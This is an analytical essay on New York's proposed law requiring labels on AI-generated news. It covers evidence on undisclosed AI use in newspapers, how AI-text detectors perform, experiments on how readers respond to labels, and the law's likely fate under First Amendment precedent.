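To see how many newspapers told readers about their use of AI, Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any mention of AI. Seven mentioned it. In the version of the audit presented in July 2026, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) reported five disclosures in a sample of 100. In both samples, at least 95% of the flagged articles carried no notice.

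 The seven notices in the first sample of 200 are also too few to show which kinds of paper disclose.

Of the 200 papers in the same sample, 186 had no public AI policy that the team could find, 12 had one that allowed AI, and two had one that banned it. Opponents argue that newsrooms' own policies make a law unnecessary. Written guidelines are common at large outlets, but the papers that publish most of the AI-written news mostly don't have them.

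Russell and colleagues also checked facts in 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 it classed as human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and five of the human ones. AI may not have caused the whole gap, because a newspaper too short of staff to write its own stories is probably too short of staff to check them, but readers face the higher risk whatever the cause.

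### How detectors work

The accuracy of these figures depends on the detector, Pangram, and some of the audit's authors work for the company that makes it. Pangram's developers train a neural network to distinguish human from AI writing by giving it many human texts, each paired with an AI-written counterpart. GPTZero, a rival detector, relies more on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies through the text, because AI prose tends to be evenly predictable. Both detectors give a text a score and classify it by comparing that score with a threshold.

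Raising a detector's threshold for flagging text as AI-written reduces false accusations but lets more AI text go undetected (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the two economists tested detectors on 1,992 human texts, including 300 news articles, and on AI versions of each. One detector, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on texts as long as a news article or longer.

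In the audit's own check, Pangram flagged five (0.1%) of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than 200 of the audit's news articles, but it flagged roughly 17,000. False alarms on purely human writing therefore can't explain the 9% figure.

Text that a person wrote and AI then polished is harder to classify. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had AI models improve the grammar and flow of reviews of scientific papers from 2017 or earlier without changing the content. The table shows their result alongside a June 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, which used passages of about 500 words from blogs, fiction and scientific papers.

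| Text | Tested by | Pangram's verdict was "AI" | GPTZero's verdict was "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| AI-written from a simple prompt | Epoch AI | 100% | 99% |
| AI-written in imitation of a particular author | Epoch AI | 90% | 89% |
| Human-written, then polished by AI | Saha and colleagues | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Even a 3% error rate could affect many articles, because editing with AI is very common. Russell and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of journalists used AI to edit their work. If AI had polished half of all newspaper articles and the 3% rate held for news, human articles polished with AI would make up about 1.5 percentage points of the 5.2% of articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated.

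Detectors also struggle with partial use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university applications from before ChatGPT and found much higher false-positive rates when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI editing leaves no consistent pattern of style, which may explain this. Editing does make some words more common, such as "notably", which appeared 27 times as often in the AI-edited texts as in human ones.

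### Could a detector prove a violation?

Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a rule that allows AI polishing but forbids AI writing. Fahy reads New York's label rule as drawing much the same line. A reporter who wrote her own article and had a chatbot tidy it could get the same verdict as one who had the chatbot write everything.

Accuracy also depends on the detector. In Epoch AI's test, a third program, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 4% of human passages, most of them fiction. Suppose a detector with that error rate checks 1,000 news articles, 50 of them written by AI. If it flags all 50, it would also flag 38 of the 950 human articles, so humans would have written more than four in ten of the flagged articles. An attorney general who relied on such a tool to screen the state's news would wrongly accuse many reporters.

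Even a perfectly accurate AI detector couldn't prove the whole case, because the copyright exemption can depend on who made the creative changes, and a detector can't show that.

The evidence is much stronger against a site that publishes AI text in bulk. If reporters had written a site's 300 stories and used AI only to polish them, a detector with a 3% error rate would label about nine of them AI-generated. If it labelled 280 that way, polishing would be a very poor explanation. Errors may cluster, since one writer's style could cause repeated mistakes, but they are very unlikely to cluster on that scale. The Maryland team found one such site, the *Argonaut*, whose invented reporters published only AI-generated articles.

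A publisher that wanted to hide its use of AI could still make detection harder. Epoch AI gave models five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style, and Pangram failed to detect 10% of the results. It missed 25% in scientific writing and 4% in blogs. The test did not include news. The method takes little skill, and any newspaper could take sample passages from its own archive.

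The attorney general should at least have no trouble getting complaints, because amateur investigators already run published articles through Pangram. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the tool has been credited with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. These investigators could give the attorney general a reason to look, but they could also overwhelm the office with weak accusations about polished text.

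### What readers do when they see a label

In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments about articles by humans and six AI models. They could not reliably tell the two apart, even when the AI articles came from small models that run on ordinary computers. So a label would give readers information they can't reliably get from the text.

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports the largest of the recent label experiments, two online studies with 4,976 people in all. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, with no news outlet named. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of them. Some participants saw no labels, some saw a label on every AI headline, and for others the researchers deliberately labelled human headlines as well.

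The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Perceived accuracy of the AI headlines fell by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Willingness to share them fell by about 0.1, which could be due to chance. When the label was wrongly attached to human-written headlines, their combined ratings for accuracy and sharing fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points.

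These effects are small. Labelling a headline "false" had more than three times the negative effect of labelling it AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones, by 0.23 points, so the AI label roughly cancelled that advantage.

Headlines without a source give readers less information than most news does, but the result seems to carry over to full articles. Altay and Gilardi report that in an earlier experiment by Toff and Simon, readers also trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, although they didn't judge them less accurate or less fair. Listing the article's sources greatly reduced the loss of trust.

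The result for human-written headlines is the most worrying one for newspapers. If an editor labelled everything to be safe, as the R Street Institute predicts small newsrooms would, stories that reporters wrote themselves would needlessly lose some credibility. The result also gives publishers a motive besides copyright to avoid labels wherever the exemption allows.

### Does the wording matter?

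A label such as "AI-generated" doesn't explain what the AI did, and readers seem to assume it did everything. Altay and Gilardi's second study involved about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom received a definition of the label before they saw any headlines. One group learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style, which is close to what newsrooms call "AI-assisted". Another learned that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources, and AI had written a first draft. A third learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

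The label lowered ratings by about 0.1 points when participants got no definition, and by almost as much when they were told that AI had done everything. Ratings showed no detectable drop with either of the milder definitions. People apparently assume that a label without a definition means AI did all the work.

Under New York's act, an article that AI drafted from a reporter's sources would often need a label. The act doesn't fix the label's wording and appears to leave publishers free to add to it. A newspaper could write, for example, that its reporter gathered the facts and generative AI substantially created the text. On Altay and Gilardi's evidence, this longer label might reduce readers' trust only slightly or not at all.

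A smaller study suggests that explanations can also backfire. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had 40 people read short articles about politics and lifestyle in three laboratory sessions. Everyone first read articles with no disclosure. Half then read articles with a one-line notice, and the other half read articles with a paragraph that described AI's role, gave an address for reporting errors and stated that human editors had reviewed the text.

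The one-line notice had no measurable effect on trust. The paragraph-long notice reduced trust in the lifestyle articles, from 9.9 to 9.2 on a scale that goes up to 15, but not in the political ones. At the end of each session, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. Half said yes when there was no disclosure, compared with 44% with the one-line notice and 28% with the paragraph-long one.

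The promise of human review did not protect trust in the study by Prajod and colleagues, even though Altay and Gilardi trace readers' aversion to a belief that nobody supervises the AI. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Prajod and colleagues put the promise inside a long notice that also detailed everything AI had done. A fair test would add one sentence about human review to a short label and change nothing else. Readers might also be right to discount such a sentence, given how often newsroom checks have failed.

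The study included two versions of the one-line notice. One said that AI had helped with the final edit, and the other read "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", which is close to what New York would require. Half of the readers would subscribe after the first version and 37.5% after the second. The percentages imply a group of only 16 people, so the difference is two readers, which is weak evidence that "AI-assisted" wording works better. The articles also differed, since AI had done more of the writing in those with the second notice.

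The study is weak evidence because its final analysis included only 34 people, most of them aged 25 to 34 and recruited around a research institute. The sessions without disclosure always came first, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain part of any change. Altay and Gilardi's result deserves far more weight because they varied only the explanation and had thousands of participants.

In the smaller study, the researchers dropped six of the original 40 people for missing or not reading the notice in at least one session, although it was at the top of the article and the instructions told them to read it. More people would probably miss it on a phone with no researcher in the room.

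### Do readers trust unlabelled news more?

The bill's supporters hope labels will raise trust in the rest of the news, and there is some reason to expect this. When fact-checkers mark some false stories as false, people can become more likely to believe unmarked stories, which psychologists call the implied truth effect.

Altay and Gilardi looked for the same effect with AI labels and didn't find it. In both studies, unlabelled headlines got about the same ratings whether or not other headlines carried labels. Seeing labels also didn't change how much participants trusted news or journalists in general. These results should reassure editors who fear that a few labels would make readers suspicious of everything.

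However, the second study couldn't show whether readers trust an unlabelled headline more when they assume a person wrote it. The researchers told all participants, including those who saw no labels, that any AI-generated headline would be labelled, so everyone had the same reason to make that assumption. A law might lead readers to that assumption gradually, as they learned that publishers had to label AI-written news.

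The copyright exemption in the passed version of New York's bill could let many mostly AI-written articles appear without a label. If readers came to treat the lack of a label as a sign of human work, the exemption would mislead them about articles that both AI and people helped write.

### What people ask for

In Pew research cited by Russell and colleagues, 76% of Americans thought it important to know whether AI had made the text they were reading. More than 60% of respondents to a 2025 survey by Trusting News, a project that helps newsrooms earn public trust, said that news organisations should use AI only if they set clear ethical policies, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that only 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news, and 30% with news made by AI and people together.

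The participants in Prajod and colleagues' experiment were just as keen on disclosure. In interviews, 24 of the 34 wanted the government to regulate AI disclosure in news, and half said they would think better of an outlet that disclosed its use of AI. Twenty-two preferred the detailed notice to the short one, although only the detailed notice reduced subscriptions.

Someone can reasonably want to know that AI wrote an article and then trust it less, just as people read ingredient lists partly to decide what not to buy. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, 62% of participants expected the label to make headlines seem less true to them, but a large majority still supported labelling AI-generated news. This is a commercial problem for publishers, because readers may support disclosure in a survey and then punish an outlet that practises it.

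### The sponsors' 76%

In the New York State Senate announcement, Fahy linked the sponsors' figure on AI copying journalism to public trust. The figure comes from the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's national lobby group. Fahy said "more than" 76%, but NAB's *New Survey Reveals Public Concern Over AI's Impact on Journalism* (2025) gives 76%. The survey question didn't cover newsrooms that publish AI's work without a label.

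The press release names the polling firm, OnMessage, but gives no sample size, dates or exact questions. Radio Ink's *Poll* describes the respondents as voters, a narrower group than Americans. The broadcasters used the survey to promote a different law, a congressional ban on AI companies reproducing journalism without permission or payment, which 77% of respondents supported.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents considered information produced by AI untrustworthy and only 26% trusted it, which would have supported the sponsors' case better than the figure they cited. Pew found that 76%, the same percentage the sponsors cited, thought it was important to know whether AI made a text. That is stronger evidence still, because Pew is a research organisation with no stake in the bill. The sponsors are right that the public wants to know about AI-written news, but the figure they chose doesn't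 show this.

### Informing readers or restoring trust?

The evidence supports the aim of informing readers. Newspapers publish a good deal of AI-written text and rarely disclose it, and readers can't identify it by reading closely. A label might also prompt some readers to check sources. Participants in Prajod and colleagues' study could spend tokens to see the source behind an article, and they did so for 31% of the articles without a disclosure and 42% of those with a one-line notice. Most said they checked out of curiosity about the topic, so the increase may not reflect distrust. Checking is still useful when articles contain errors as often as the Maryland team found.

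A label describes how a publisher made an article and is a poor guide to whether the article is true. Altay and Gilardi's participants gave labelled headlines lower ratings whether they were accurate or false. The researchers recommend labelling false AI content as false, which the label rule doesn't require.

There is much less support for the aim of restoring trust. In these experiments, labels left trust in labelled news unchanged or lowered it, and they didn't raise trust in unlabelled news. That isn't a reason to hide AI use, since trust that depends on readers not knowing how a paper works is hardly worth protecting.

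The best remaining argument for labels is that readers may lose more trust if they learn from someone else that their local paper has been printing chatbot stories for a year than if the paper had labelled them. None of these experiments tested that. They compared labels with no labels in a single sitting of an hour or less, and no participants discovered undisclosed AI use during it.

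## Could the courts or the federal government block the label rule?

If Hochul signs the bill, a judge could well block the label rule before anyone pays a fine. Because the rule orders publishers to print something, the state would have to justify it under the First Amendment, and readers' inability to spot AI-written news would also matter there. News is editorial speech, and the rule would probably fail the test courts use for such speech, though it would probably pass the easier test for advertising. The federal government is a smaller threat, since President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws can't cancel a New York statute by itself.

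### Facts count as compelled speech too

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire couldn't punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate. Purnell relied on that case when he attacked the February version.

New York's label is a statement of fact, but that helps the state less than one might expect. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had previously raised had gone to charities. The Court saw no constitutional difference between compelling facts and compelling opinions. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* applies the same principle to AI bills and objects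 to compelling an opinion, a fact "or even just metadata".

New York's lawyers would quote a footnote in *Riley* in which the Court wrote that a state could require a fundraiser to disclose that he was a professional. A label stating that AI wrote an article is arguably closer to that disclosure than to a financial breakdown.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, and few laws survive it. Under that test, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

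### A newspaper, a lawyer and some pregnancy clinics

The opponents' main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*. The *Miami Herald* had printed two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida House of Representatives in 1972. Florida law entitled a candidate whom a newspaper had attacked to a free reply of equal length, but the *Herald* refused to print one. The Court unanimously struck down the law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case. The justices thought that editors facing the cost of replies might avoid controversy. They added that the law would be invalid even if a reply cost nothing, because it intruded on "editorial control and judgment".

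A six-word label takes up far less room than a politician's reply, and it doesn't give space to an opponent. But the Court's second reason doesn't depend on length. If deciding what appears at the top of an article is an editor's job, a law that requires a label there interferes with that job.

New York would prefer a court to use the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, but not for the drawing of the device or the legal advice in the same advertisement. It considered requiring an advertiser to add a fact much less serious than preventing him from speaking.

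Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of its service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a lower level of scrutiny that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied to commercial disclosures.

The Court narrowed that exception in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had ordered licensed clinics for pregnant women, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortions. Unlicensed clinics had to state that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled against both notices by five votes to four. It held that *Zauderer* didn't cover the licensed clinics' notice, because the notice described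 the state's services instead of the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The unlicensed clinics' notice failed even under *Zauderer*, because California hadn't shown that it addressed a real problem, and because the notice's 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a clinic's own advertisement.

New York's label would be short and would describe the publisher's own article, so it would avoid two of the faults the Supreme Court found in the notices in *NIFLA*. That helps only if a court accepts that *Zauderer* can apply to news.

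### Is a news story a product?

News articles probably don't count as commercial speech, which mainly means speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement for subscriptions. A newspaper doesn't lose its full First Amendment protection by charging for copies. Rottman of the Reporters Committee made this point to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, saying, "Commercial speech is relatively narrow."

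The state could argue that news is also a product, and that readers deserve to know how a company made it, as they do with food. But unlike a food label, which doesn't change the food, a label at the top of an article becomes part of what the publisher tells its readers. Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, says without qualification that judges would use strict scrutiny. That is the most likely result, but he is a little too certain, because no court has ruled on a label for AI-written news.

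Courts could apply a less strict test for two other reasons. They review campaign disclosure laws under an intermediate standard called exacting scrutiny, which requires an important state interest and a rule that closely fits it. Broadcasting also has weaker protection than print. In 1969, five years before *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that gave people a right to reply to personal attacks on radio, because frequencies were scarce and the government licensed them. Rottman accepts that federal rules have long made media outlets disclose business details such as ownership. But New York doesn't license stations, and its label rule treats a radio bulletin and a newsletter alike, so the scarcity argument would only partly help the state.

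### The label rule under strict scrutiny

The state would first need a compelling interest. Its best candidate is protecting readers from false news that looks professional. Restoring trust in the press, which Fahy also gives as an aim, is a weaker one. In *Tornillo*, the Court called a responsible press desirable but wrote that "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated" (reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo*).

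Calvert doubts that labels would raise trust anyway. He cites Pew figures from February 2026, in which 57% of Americans had low confidence in journalists to act in the public's interest. Some 61% of Democrats and Democratic leaners had confidence, against 25% of Republicans and Republican leaners. He suspects that a notice about AI won't overcome such old and partisan distrust. The label experiments found no gain in trust, which supports his view.

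The state would next have to prove a real harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state couldn't show that the games caused the damage it feared. New York asserts in its findings that there is "ample evidence" that AI-generated content is false or plagiarised, but cites none. Its lawyers could make a stronger case with the Maryland audit, which found that newspapers almost never disclosed AI use and that the AI articles were far more likely to contain a false claim. The audit is respectable evidence of a problem but much weaker evidence for requiring labels, because nobody has shown that labels help readers separate true stories from false ones.

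The state's case looks weakest on the fit between the rule and its aim. The rule covers accurate stories, as the New York State Broadcasters Association complains, and misses many inaccurate ones. An unchecked chatbot draft can lose its label once someone has added enough creative writing to make it eligible for copyright. A judge would ask why a state worried about false news had written an exemption that has nothing to do with accuracy. The *NIFLA* majority reasoned similarly when it criticised California for exempting most of the clinics that served the same women.

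The exemption reduces the amount of speech that New York compels, which helps the state's case. But a law that compels little speech still fails strict scrutiny if it is poorly tailored to its goal.

Finally, a court would ask whether a less intrusive measure could work. FIRE argues that lawmakers should rely on existing defamation and fraud law before they compel disclaimers on AI content. But defamation law wouldn't cover much AI-written news. An invented rainfall statistic, for example, doesn't defame anyone, and a free website that publishes it may not have defrauded anyone.

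A narrower statute might forbid publishers from claiming that a person wrote a machine-written article. It would cover sites like the *Argonaut*, with its invented reporters, but not honest newsrooms, though a site could avoid the rule by printing no byline. The state could also publish a standard label and invite newsrooms to adopt it, but the newsrooms with the most to hide wouldn't use it.

In *Riley*, the Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' figures itself instead of making them recite the numbers. New York's one good answer is that a state can't publish a list of AI-written articles, because only the publisher knows for certain how it made them. That probably wouldn't make up for the rule's poor fit, and a court applying strict scrutiny would more likely strike the rule down than uphold it.

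### The label rule under *Zauderer*

Most of these problems shrink under the gentler test. The label is factual when a chatbot wrote every word. It is less clearly factual when an editor has rewritten half the draft, because whether the article is still "substantially" AI-generated is then a matter of judgment, and the publisher may honestly disagree.

Rottman mainly argues that the label isn't neutral. He says it makes a news organisation adopt "the government's preferred messaging" and, by singling out one technology, forces the publisher to "take a position on this public controversy". *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) gives this argument some support. Other courts had asked only whether the required information was true, while the Supreme Court in *NIFLA* considered how controversial the topic was.

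The label doesn't imply that AI is bad, and a publisher can print it and defend its use of AI in the next line. People do argue about AI in newsrooms, but if a dispute about a technology were enough to make a plain fact about it "controversial", hardly any warning on a contested product would survive a court challenge. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to read *NIFLA* that broadly when it upheld a Berkeley, California, rule requiring shops to tell phone buyers about federal radiation guidelines. Rottman's point is stronger under strict scrutiny, where the state needs a very good reason to require even a neutral message.

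The state's reason for requiring a label matters under *Zauderer* too, and an older case about milk could weaken New York's defense. Vermont required labels on dairy products from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, but it didn't claim that the milk was unsafe. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that consumers' curiosity alone couldn't justify requiring even an accurate label. Five years later the same court upheld Vermont's label requirement for lamps containing mercury, because the state wanted to keep mercury out of the environment.

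Pew's finding that most Americans want to know whether AI wrote a text would do little to help the bill in court. New York would have to rest its case on deception and error. It could argue that readers assume a person wrote an unlabelled article and can't find out otherwise, and that AI articles contain more mistakes. Those arguments should satisfy a test that requires only a reasonable connection between the rule and the state's purpose.

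The burden is also light, because the act does not set a type size, require translations or explicitly require newsrooms to keep records. An opponent would argue that newsrooms must still keep drafts to defend themselves against the attorney general. Even so, the rule would probably survive review under *Zauderer*.

### The interest in "human news work"

The New York State Senate's final version of the bill no longer contains the clauses on jobs, but section 1800 still includes a finding of a state interest in "the preservation of human news work". Opponents would cite this finding early in a court challenge. Purnell already quotes it in his October article for the R Street Institute to dispute supporters' description of the bill as a transparency measure.

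A label can protect jobs only by making AI-written news less attractive, so that publishers keep paying reporters. If that is the purpose, the state is making publishers disparage one of their products to protect the people who make another, and the rule would be very hard to defend under strict scrutiny. Statements from the bill's supporters don't help the state's case. In the memos that the Writers Guild of America East collected, CWA District 1 praised the bill in the same sentence for prohibiting job replacement and for letting the public know where its news comes from. Those memos concerned the February version, but a judge might still read them as a guide to what the sponsors wanted.

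The finding weakens the state's defence but does not defeat it. Under strict scrutiny, the government must rely on purposes the legislature actually had, not ones its lawyers thought of later. Informing readers meets that condition, because the findings describe false AI content as "a disservice to the public" before they mention jobs, and they present the interest in human news work as following from that harm. Under *Zauderer*, a second motive would hardly matter.

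Lawmakers could delete the sentence in a chapter amendment. A judge could still look up the earlier text, but the state would have less to explain.

The Writers Guild of America West offered another justification in the same packet, warning that manipulative AI could damage the integrity of news in an election year. The state would struggle to rely on this justification because the findings don't mention elections and the rule covers football reports as well as campaign coverage.

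### The best defence of the label

A defender of the rule would stress that it requires little. The label is short and true, the rule doesn't ban any story, and an editor can add that a reporter gathered the facts and a colleague checked them. The bill's supporters haven't developed this argument in public. In its statement on the bill's passage, the Writers Guild of America East says the rule is legal but gives little legal reasoning.

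Lawyers have made the argument about other disclosure laws. A post on the Maryland Appellate Blog (2020) called it "dubious" that disclosing who bought a political advertisement materially infringes a newspaper's editorial control. In the same dispute, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, argued that media companies deserve no extra protection when they aren't doing traditional press work. That argument offers less support for the label rule, because publishing news stories is central to traditional press work.

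The Supreme Court has also upheld labelling rules. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), better known for freeing corporate election spending, eight of the nine justices upheld a rule that political advertisements name whoever is responsible for them. The Court reasoned that such notices don't prevent anyone from speaking. In *Lewis Publishing Co. v. Morgan* (1913), it upheld a federal law that required newspapers to mark paid articles as advertisements if they wanted cheap postage.

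The 1913 case is probably the closest thing New York has to a precedent, since it put a compulsory label on text inside a newspaper. But it predates most modern First Amendment law, and the Court treated the label as a condition of a postal subsidy. Both rulings also concern telling readers who paid for speech, which reveals a hidden motive, and a chatbot has no client to disclose. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, reasoning that leaving out an author's name is a choice about content like any other. A publisher could argue that leaving out whether a person or AI wrote a story is the same kind of choice.

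### What other courts have done with disclosure laws

The most relevant recent ruling is *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to publish details of the political advertisements they carried. These details were the buyer's identity, the amount paid and the people who controlled the buyer, according to *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019) on Eric Goldman's blog. Publishers had to keep the records for a year after the election and produce them on request.

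*The Washington Post*, *The Baltimore Sun* and other publishers sued and won, according to the Fourth Circuit's *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019). The appeals court found the law's aims important but its methods too indirect and burdensome, according to Justia's *The Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). It didn't decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because the law failed even exacting scrutiny, a less demanding test. One weakness was that Russia had mostly used social media, not newspaper sites. New York's rule has a similar mismatch, since established newsrooms are easier to regulate than the anonymous copycat sites that worry Fahy.

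The table compares the Maryland law with three from California that federal courts have also ruled on.

| Law | What it required | Ruling | How New York's label rule differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's online political advertising law | Platforms publish and keep details of political advertisements | Fourth Circuit upheld an order blocking it for the publishers that sued, 2019 | It applies to the publisher's own articles, which courts protect more than advertising space; it has no explicit record-keeping duty |
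| California's AB 2839 | No deceptive AI election content; satire needed a large label | A federal judge blocked most of it in 2024 and ruled against it in 2025 | It bans no content and sets no type size |
| California's AB 2655 | Large platforms remove or label deceptive election content | The same judge held in 2025 that federal law on online platforms overrides it | It is aimed mainly at news publishers, though its wording could reach a platform |
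| California's AB 587 | Social media companies report how they handle hate speech and misinformation | Ninth Circuit found the reporting duty probably unconstitutional, 2024 | It asks for one fact, not an account of disputed policies |

The ruling on AB 2839 is less damaging to New York than it first appears. California's law required the notice on a satirical video to be at least as large as the biggest text in the video, which on some screens would have left no room for the satire itself. The judge's 2024 order left in force a small part of the law, which required a spoken notice on altered audio recordings. So a court that dislikes AI speech laws may still tolerate a modest label. However, California was trying to prevent people from being deceived about an election, and most judges would consider that more important than telling readers who drafted a routine news item such as a weather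 report.

None of these rulings binds a New York court. But the judges tended to accept the state's aim and reject its method, and the FAIR News Act would fare roughly the same under strict scrutiny.

### Can a judge stop publication?

Critics find the injunction more alarming than the fines. The R Street Institute describes a power to seek "an injunction against continued publication". The Ethics and Journalism Initiative, reporting Rottman's concerns, describes a power to halt publication of any material a court considers non-compliant. Courts are very hostile to such orders. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that had let a judge shut down a scandal sheet.

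The text is milder than these descriptions. It lets a court restrain "any further violation", and a violation means publishing substantially AI-made content without the label. A publisher can end the violation by adding the six-word label and can keep the story online. Section 1803 does not let a judge ban a story because of its subject or opinions.

The critics still have a point about what happens after an injunction is issued. Suppose a judge orders a local site not to publish any more substantially AI-made stories without a label. A month later, the editor has partly rewritten a chatbot draft and thinks it's exempt, but she isn't sure. If she publishes it without a label and the judge disagrees, she is in contempt of court, which can mean jail as well as a fine. She generally can't defend herself by arguing that the order was unconstitutional, because courts expect people to appeal an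 injunction rather than ignore it. She may well hold the story until a lawyer has looked at it, and even a two-day delay can do a news story as much harm as a ban.

A judge could limit the harm by ordering the site to label specific items rather than to obey the whole statute. Lawmakers could remove the danger by making fines the only remedy.

### Vagueness and selective enforcement

Calvert also objects on due process grounds. A law is void for vagueness if people can't tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when a law restricts speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside federal findings against Fox and ABC for brief swearing and nudity on television because the regulator had changed its policy without fair notice.

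The undefined word "substantially" is an obvious target for a legal challenge. Fahy's two explanations of it don't match. The problem is worse because the rule doesn't require a publisher to act knowingly, so an honest mistake about the word's meaning is still a violation. The copyright exemption adds a second uncertain standard.

However, many valid laws use the word "substantial", and a site that posts raw chatbot articles can't object that the rule is unclear about someone else's half-edited draft. A vagueness challenge is therefore more likely to succeed in a case about one borderline article, or to persuade a judge to read the word narrowly, than to bring down the whole rule. Defining the word in a chapter amendment would remove most of the problem.

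Vague wording also gives the enforcer more discretion, which worries the free-speech groups most. In a 16 June statement quoted by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, FIRE objected that judges and state lawyers would police which new tools newsrooms and other speakers use, and how. It also warned that the bill could chill critical coverage of the officials who enforce it. Rottman thinks the government would be tempted to use such a power to "skew public discourse" in its own favor.

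For example, a newspaper might investigate the attorney general's campaign donors, and a few weeks later the attorney general's office could use a subpoena to ask whether a chatbot wrote the paper's high school sports reports. The possible fine is $1,000, but searching a year of drafts and editing logs might cost a small paper many times that, even if the office never goes to court.

The paper would have some protection. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. New York's shield law might also help, since drafts and notes are unpublished material. But in a dispute over who wrote an article, New York's attorney general could often meet the law's conditions for getting them.

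These remedies cost money and come late. The concern also extends beyond New York. Calvert reports that supporters expect the same language to appear in other statehouses, and some of those states may have attorneys general who are more eager to fight the press. The news associations made the broadest objection in their letter to Speaker Heastie. According to the R Street Institute, publishers and broadcasters, joined by technology and civil-society groups, warned that the bill conflicts with decades of precedent against state regulation of the press. The precedents do lean against such regulation, but the warning overstates the rule, since newspapers must obey tax, labour and consumer laws like any other business.

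### Who could sue, and how much would survive?

Publishers could sue as soon as Hochul signed the bill, without waiting for a fine. They would need to show that they intend to do something the rule arguably forbids and that they face a credible threat of enforcement. The broadcasters have predicted that the exemption will cover nearly everything they air, which could weaken their case, since a judge might ask how a rule that barely applies to them harms them. A newspaper that already publishes lightly edited AI summaries without a label would make a better plaintiff.

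A victory might also protect only the publishers that brought the case. In Maryland, the judge barred the state from applying its law to the newspapers that had sued. A trade association can sue for its members, but the state could still enforce the law against a blogger who belonged to none until a higher court settled the matter.

The bill has a severability clause, under which the rest of the law stands if a court strikes down part of it. The label rule and the fines would therefore survive if a judge found the injunction power unconstitutional. The clause would be of no use if the label rule itself were struck down, because the rest of the article only defines the rule's terms and enforces it.

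If a judge struck down only the sentence containing the copyright exemption, finding it too vague, the label rule would cover far more journalism than the legislature voted for, including much of what the broadcasters now count as exempt. Read literally, the severability clause requires this result, because it says lawmakers would have passed the act without any invalid part. But a judge would hesitate to widen a speech restriction on free-speech grounds, and might instead strike down both sentences of section 1802.

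### What Washington could do

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws, hours after Hochul signed the law on AI performers in advertisements. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the order directed the US attorney general to set up an AI litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that make developers or deployers of AI disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. A newspaper that publishes chatbot copy could count as a deployer, so the label rule is the kind of law the order targets.

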